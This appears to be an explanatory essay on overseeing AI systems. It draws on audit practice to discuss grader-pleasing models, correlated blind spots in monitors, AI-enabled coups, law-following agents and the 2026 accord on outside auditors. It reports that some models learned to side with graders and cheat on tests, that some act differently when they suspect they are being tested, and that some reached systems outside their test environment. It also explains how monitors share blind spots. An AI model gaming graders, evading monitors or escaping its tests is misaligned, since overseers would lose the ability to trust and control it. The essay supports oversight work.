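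Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also sided increasingly with the grader over users and developers, although the trend was stronger in some tests than others. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 points. This is good evidence that training can produce a habit of siding with the grader, but it doesn't show how common the habit is in products on sale, because companies normally add safety training before they release a model, and o3 is now old.

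Højmark and colleagues count a monitor that watches a model in use as a kind of grader. If a company trains its agent until the monitor stops raising alerts, the agent may have learned to obey the rules, or only to avoid being flagged. Audit offices have the same difficulty when an indicator stops producing alerts, and random checks help them tell whether the problem has disappeared. An AI company similarly needs some checks that it never uses in training, preferably run by someone else.

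Punishment also works differently on people and AI models. A director who arranges cover bids knows that it is fraud, and a heavy enough penalty may deter them. Developers normally respond to a model's bad behaviour by training against it. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may only correct the model's beliefs about what earns a reward in that situation, and leave it as disposed to seek the grader's approval as before.

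Testing is also less reliable if models change their behaviour according to who is testing them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an August 2026 report from the non-profit lab Transluce that leading models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to, even when the task is the same. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI labs. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer ones no longer reveal this.

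Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, therefore wants auditors to sample what models do in situations that don't look like tests. Steinhardt objects that such samples can't reveal a new problem before it happens. He is right, but Brazil's audit lottery had the same limitation and was still the best measure of how much corruption the other methods missed.

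### Two monitors with one blind spot

A second monitor seems an obvious safeguard. If each of two monitors misses 10% of violations, and their mistakes have nothing to do with each other, both miss the same violation only 1% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1−p)

where p is the share that each misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A ρ of 0 means that the mistakes are independent, and a ρ of 1 means that the monitors always miss the same cases. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The next table shows what happens to 1,000 violations, of which the first monitor misses 100.

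| Correlation (ρ) | Caught by the second monitor | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 72 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 82 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |

Adding a weak monitor with different blind spots can therefore catch more violations than adding a strong one with the same blind spots. A second monitor that misses half of all violations would leave only 5% undetected if its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's. That is slightly less than the 5.5% left by the much better monitor whose mistakes have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's.

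Researchers have measured how alike the mistakes of real models are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from a measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree here if both are right or both are wrong. When they have the same error rate, k equals the correlation ρ. In the example with ρ = 0.5, both monitors catch 85.5% of violations and both miss 5.5%, so they agree on 91%. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82%, so k is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for each model's confidence and to stop counting two different wrong answers as agreement.

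They then sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. If that trend has continued, buying the monitor from a rival company protects less than it seems to, and protects least when the models are most accurate.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

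These results come from exam-style questions and from models that are now about two years old. They also show a correlation, and nobody has tested whether making two models less alike would make one a fairer judge of the other. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies that found language models also favour their own output. A monitor with that preference could be lenient toward an agent built from the same model without intending to protect it.

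Five copies of one monitor can all miss the same fraud without any bribe, which weakens the argument that several overseers are safer because an official would have to bribe each one separately. To find out how much protection a second monitor adds, a buyer should test both on the same violations and count the ones that both miss, because that number can't be calculated from their separate miss rates.

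### What is easier with software than with auditors

A developer can test an AI monitor on thousands of planted violations in an afternoon, while an audit office can plant perhaps 20 cases in a human auditor's work before the auditor suspects a test. If the monitor catches all of 3,000 planted violations, the office can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than 0.1% of violations like those.

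The office can also test an AI monitor for favouritism much more directly than it can test a human auditor. Brazilian researchers needed thousands of decisions and a lottery to find that audit-court councillors were lenient towards mayors of the party that had appointed them. With an AI monitor, a tester can submit the same file twice, changing only the mayor's party, and see whether the verdict changes. This wouldn't work with a person, who would remember the first file. Repeating the test with 1,000 files would reveal even a small bias.

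A monitor can also read every record, so a dishonest buyer can't count on escaping scrutiny because auditors lack time. This helps only if the records contain evidence of the dishonesty.

The test results apply only to the version of the monitor that was tested, so somebody has to repeat the tests each time the developer changes it, for example by retraining. The planted cases must stay secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the monitor to catch those specific cases. They must also resemble real violations, because a monitor that catches 3,000 crude forgeries may miss a subtle one.

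Mistakes also spread further. An auditor who takes bribes compromises the files they handle, and colleagues may notice. If copies of one AI monitor review every tender in the country, one flaw affects every tender, and there is no colleague with different habits who might notice it.

### Leaders who need fewer people

Today, a mayor who wants to rig a road tender needs help from a clerk, an evaluation committee and perhaps an auditor. Any of them can refuse or talk to a newspaper. If AI agents do all three jobs and take orders from the mayor, the mayor can rig the tender with one instruction.

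Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) apply this reasoning to whole countries in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Their online summary, *AI-enabled coups*, notes that even dictators now rely on other people, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. AI that outperforms the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer systems could make many of those people unnecessary. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

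"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. The leaders of an institution could make its AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that is hard to detect. Or a few people could have sole access to the most powerful systems, either because one project is far ahead of the others or because a small group controls that project from inside.

No one has staged such a coup, so this argument is about the future. Seizing a country may also still take physical force, which soldiers could refuse to use. But AI can make a difference without replacing everyone. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with a 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all 100 go along is 0.6%. If AI reduces the number to 20, the chance rises to 36%. Real people influence each other, so the true figures would differ, but each person AI replaces is one fewer who could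 refuse.

Readers on the forum LessWrong debated how this danger relates to the danger of AI systems seizing power themselves. If an AI carried out a coup and handed power back to its human master, that would suggest it was at least obedient. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* replied that the plotters would have to trust their AI with everything and could hardly use other people to control it, so a disloyal AI could easily take over. If that is right, checks on leaders also protect against an AI takeover, and a government shouldn't relax one set of checks to strengthen the other.

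The argument gives watchdogs a reason to be careful about replacing auditors with software. An audit office with 500 employees is slow and sometimes corrupt, but a president who wants it to ignore wrongdoing has to worry that any of those 500 people might resist. If 20 people and one model do the same work, the president only has to worry about those 20 and whoever controls the model.

### Should an AI agent refuse an illegal order?

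One proposed answer is for developers to design AI agents to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues for this because agents that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert could also do things that would be crimes if a person did them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that a government should verify that agents are designed this way before giving them any official power, and that they should obey the law "even when instructed not to".

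In the invented town, the mayor might tell the agent to publish the notice for five days when the law requires fifteen. A law-following agent would refuse, as an honest clerk would. It would refuse every mayor in the country the same way, and a mayor couldn't threaten to transfer it to another department.

The proposal works less well where the law is unclear, for example about how narrow a specification may be. An agent that refuses every doubtful order would halt the town's purchasing. Legal disputes at the top of government can be harder still. When President Trump dismissed the inspectors general without the required notice to Congress, an agent might have been ordered to close their computer accounts. It would have had to decide whether the dismissals were valid, months before any court ruled.

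Political steering is a different problem because it can be entirely legal. A chief auditor who opens only the opposition's files may not break a rule by opening any one of them. A government with a large majority can also change the law, and its law-following agents would then enforce the new version. The proposal protects best against leaders who break clear laws they can't change.

Some of the objections are about law and engineering. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons with full rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines whether existing law could accommodate such a status and whether the idea is technically feasible. It is also unsettled which systems would have these duties, since experts still debate what counts as an AI agent, according to LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following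 AI*. Fining a program has no effect on it, so some person or company would have to be held responsible for what it does.

The experiment with o3 raises what may be the hardest problem for verification. A model that tries to please its grader will obey the law while it is being tested, so the test can't show what the model would do for a leader who also controlled the grader.

### Who picks the auditors of AI companies?

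Since the companies that build the models have so much control over the monitors, somebody has to check the companies. In the United States, the main plan is a voluntary agreement that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test environment.

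*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. A company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board should then receive the reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

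On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" for the board committee to meet by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

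Each company hires its own auditor, so it will presumably choose and pay that auditor. Factories in Gujarat had the same arrangement before the experiment there, and their auditors routinely reported illegal pollution as legal. An AI auditor has another reason to be lenient, because the accord has only six signatories and losing one as a client means losing a sixth of the customers the accord creates.

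Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's controls and then judge them, or accept an assignment too narrow to cover the main risks. The gaps are real, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from rules that keep out less qualified competitors. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that, without rules, careful auditors will lose business to careless ones.

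Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they had to police themselves (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole effort. The text leaves open whether the steps will later become law. Illinois already requires audits, but the Chicago Tribune column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) points out that the law relies on a profession that does not yet exist.

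Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a stronger version in September 2026. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, have about as much access as the companies' own risk teams, and be free to publish what they find. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from their reports, but could not remove findings for being unfavourable.

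Chiodo supports the access because he thinks auditors need to talk to employees and make no progress with a million documents. But he expects auditors to find it hard to criticise their friends if they have a desk in the building and drink with the staff on Fridays. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Moving the evaluators to a different company every year or so would probably help. Edwards also expects political and commercial interests to decide what a company removes from the reports. A third party, such as a judge, could settle disputes about those removals.

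Gujarat's remedy was to assign auditors at random, pay them from a common pool and have others recheck some of their work. Six companies could easily pay into one fund, and a lottery among even four qualified firms would stop a company from choosing the most lenient one. Rechecks are harder to arrange because a second team would need the same access to secret models, but without rechecks an auditor would risk little by writing a report that was too favorable to the company.

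The accord's layers also depend on each other more than they seem to. The internal team works for the company, the external auditor wants the company to hire it again, and the committee belongs to the company's board. An engineer can report bad news to several places, but all of them are connected to the company whose product would suffer.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission doesn't earn fees from these companies or need them to hire it again, although member states and the US government can put political pressure on it.

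Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers tests like those Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed, which would put such tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, a company's riskiest experiments, on models it has not yet put on sale, would still be supervised by people the company chose.
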